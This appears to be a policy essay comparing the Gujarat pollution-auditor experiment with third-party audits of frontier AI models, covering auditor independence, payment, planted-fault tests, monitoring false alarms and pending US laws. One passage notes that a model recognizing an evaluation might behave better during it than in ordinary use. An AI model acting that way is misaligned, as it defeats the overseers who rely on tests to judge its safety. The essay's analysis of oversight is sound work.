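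Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the team could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, by the colleges' measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, by the auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

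Under the old rules, 44% of readings actually exceeded the limit, and auditors reported about two-thirds of those as legal. Under the new rules, they reported about one in seven as legal. Both figures assume that auditors rarely reported legal readings as over the limit. The fabrication was easy to see in the readings for airborne particles. Under the old rules, auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, whereas the colleges found only 19% in that range.

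Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. They too reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from better firms joining the program. These firms could measure pollution properly, and the terms of the job affected whether they reported what they found. The plants under the new rules then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

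The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on each other. For example, a plant can still bribe an auditor paid by someone else, unless a second measurement might expose the false report. They also caution that the results may not apply in other industries or countries.

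For AI oversight, the experiment is good evidence that a checker's independence depends on more than its skill or formal duties. It is weaker evidence that the same reform would work, because the engineering colleges could measure the smoke again, while repeating an AI safety test doesn't show whether it was the right test.

### No archive of dangerous models

Testers of text detectors can use essays written before ChatGPT, but there is no comparable archive of AI models known to be dangerous or safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

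Judging an auditor by whether the models it clears cause harm would take far too long. Suppose that five developers each release four major models in a year, an auditor clears all 20, and none of them causes a disaster. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of such clearances could still lead to a disaster. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 models without a disaster, or 150 years at that pace.

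A regulator could instead have its engineers train a model to misbehave, then give it to auditors and see whether they find the fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. If an auditor found all of 30 planted faults, the rule of three would support a miss rate below 10% for faults of that kind. The result would be little evidence of how well the auditor finds kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought to plant.

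Another difficulty is that industrial plants and AI models, unlike archived human essays, may behave differently when tested. Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the audit. Similarly, a model that recognizes an evaluation might behave better during it than in ordinary use.

The two errors also differ greatly in cost. Suppose a needless delay to a model costs $100 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $100 billion. Holding the model back is then cheaper whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1 in 1,000. A university that tolerates one wrong finding in 100 needs to be 99% sure before it punishes a student. Model auditors should therefore accept many more false alarms than a disciplinary office, but the developer pays for every false alarm and may bear only part of the cost of a disaster.

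### Who would choose, pay and check the auditors

The auditors due by December 31 are part of a voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026. It is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to work with an "independent external auditor", who will assess whether its internal controls work, and to have a committee of its own board evaluate the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

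In Gujarat's old system, the plant hired an outside firm as its auditor. Under the accord, the company also hires its auditor, but unlike in Gujarat, a board committee will read the results. Stan lists five deadlines, including December 31 for forming an internal safety team and January 31, 2027, for having minimum internal standards in place. None is for finishing or publishing the audit. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

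CIO Dive reports that in September 2026 California enacted SB 813, on how outside organizations verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An Assembly committee analysis written before SB 813 passed describes a state commission that would set audit standards, procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration, and criteria for designating verification organizations.

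A registry lets a state remove bad auditors only if the state can identify them. Gujarat already certified its auditors, made them renew every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could disqualify them for inaccurate reports, yet auditors still filed false reports. California may well enforce its rules better, but it would still need something like the colleges' second measurements to identify bad auditors.

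Other proposals vary in how strictly they define independence. A bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) excludes a developer's affiliates from acting as its verifier. That rules out a subsidiary, but not a separate firm that earns most of its income from one developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to an audited company. It also notes that many experts own shares in frontier AI companies. Excluding all of them might leave few qualified people, so the paper allows exceptions if auditors justify and prominently disclose them.

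The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to handle accreditation, funding and independence. Its proposal is the closest to Gujarat's central pool. If the clearinghouse also assigned auditors and had a second team repeat some of their tests, it would include most of what Duflo and colleagues tried.

Auditors' access to AI models matters as much as how they are paid. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verifiers should examine the models with their own tools instead of confirming that a company's paperwork is in order. Fathom is a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of verification, but experience with AI-text detectors supports its argument for access. Researchers have measured Pangram and GPTZero on tens of thousands of texts because they could run the software themselves. An auditor who sees only the results a developer has chosen can't check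 whether they are representative.

An audit also needs consequences. Gujarat's regulator fined plants and cut off their electricity, which gave them a reason to pollute less once the reports were accurate. Fathom compares three proposals for stopping a dangerous model. A federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to block the model, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter its deployment, and OpenAI's would give the government an advisory role. OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but a developer could ignore a bad review if nobody had the power to act on it.

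Certification could make matters worse if it protects developers from lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier plan for voluntary certification that offered participating companies some legal protection. Under such a plan, a lenient certifier gives its client a legal defense as well as a good report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

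### Private auditors or government evaluators

The people who build a model may overlook its faults or have reasons to play them down. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outsiders to reduce these conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise. Specialist firms can also improve their tools quickly, as the makers of the leading text detectors did between 2023 and 2025.

Those companies had thousands of potential customers, but a model auditor has very few. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. An auditor who offends one of the five loses a fifth of the market. The institute also points out that a required government check before release works only as well as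 the agency's staff and tools allow.

Three bills in the US Congress divide AI oversight differently between government and outside organizations. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, a long wait when developers release new models every few months.

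Government evaluators can do poor work even though they don't depend on a developer's fees. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may also come to share its outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests, although their experiment suggests better incentives can overcome much of the bias.

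A mixed system looks more promising than a fully private or fully public one. Private firms could supply testers and methods, while a public body assigns the testers, pays them from a levy on developers, repeats some of their tests and decides how to act on the results. This would require fewer government specialists than a fully public system, but still enough to recognize poor work.

### Five questions to ask before outsourcing

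Anyone who plans to hand an oversight task to an outside firm can ask the same five questions about it. The answers differ sharply for a reference checker, a text detector and a model audit:

| Question | Reference checker | Text detector | Model audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the errors? | Yes, by looking up the works | Yes for human text, using old essays, but less well for edited text | Only for planted or known faults |
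| Can the judged party contest them? | Yes, by producing the cited work | Partly, with drafts and an explanation | The developer can, but it has no reason to contest a wrong clearance |
| Who pays? | Usually the publisher | Usually the university | Often the developer |
| Who may publish the results? | Outside testers have published theirs | It depends on access and the contract | Often the developer or auditor decides |
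| Who answers for mistakes? | The editor who acts on the flag | Mostly the university, since vendors limit their liability | Unsettled |

A publisher with enough staff to check the flagged references can safely outsource the search for fabricated ones, even to a mediocre tool. The editor makes the decision and can see whether the tool was right.

A university can outsource the first screening of essays once it has tested the detector on its own archive and secured the right to publish the results. The university itself should decide whether a student committed misconduct, because the student can't disprove a detector's score and the vendor accepts almost no responsibility for it.

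Monitoring software for AI systems resembles a text detector, since the company that buys it usually wants to catch misbehavior. Staff can measure its errors on logs of ordinary work and on staged attacks. But harmful actions may be so rare that most flags are wrong. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, and the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, then in a million actions it will flag nine harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The buyer needs people to review these flags, and should also ask how many harmful actions the software misses, because outsiders may bear the damage.

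The answers in the table are weakest for model audits, and the second row is especially troubling. A developer will challenge a finding that its model is dangerous, with lawyers if necessary. If the auditor wrongly clears the model, it puts the public at risk, and they have no part in the audit and may never see the report. Someone has to be able to object on their behalf, such as a public agency with access to the model and the right to order a second test.

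The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer that expects to pay for the damage would have a reason to want an auditor who finds faults. But a disaster could cost more than any company could pay, so liability can't replace the power to stop a release. Governments can hire outside firms to test models now, but developers shouldn't choose their own auditors, and a private auditor's approval shouldn't be enough to release a model that could do catastrophic harm.
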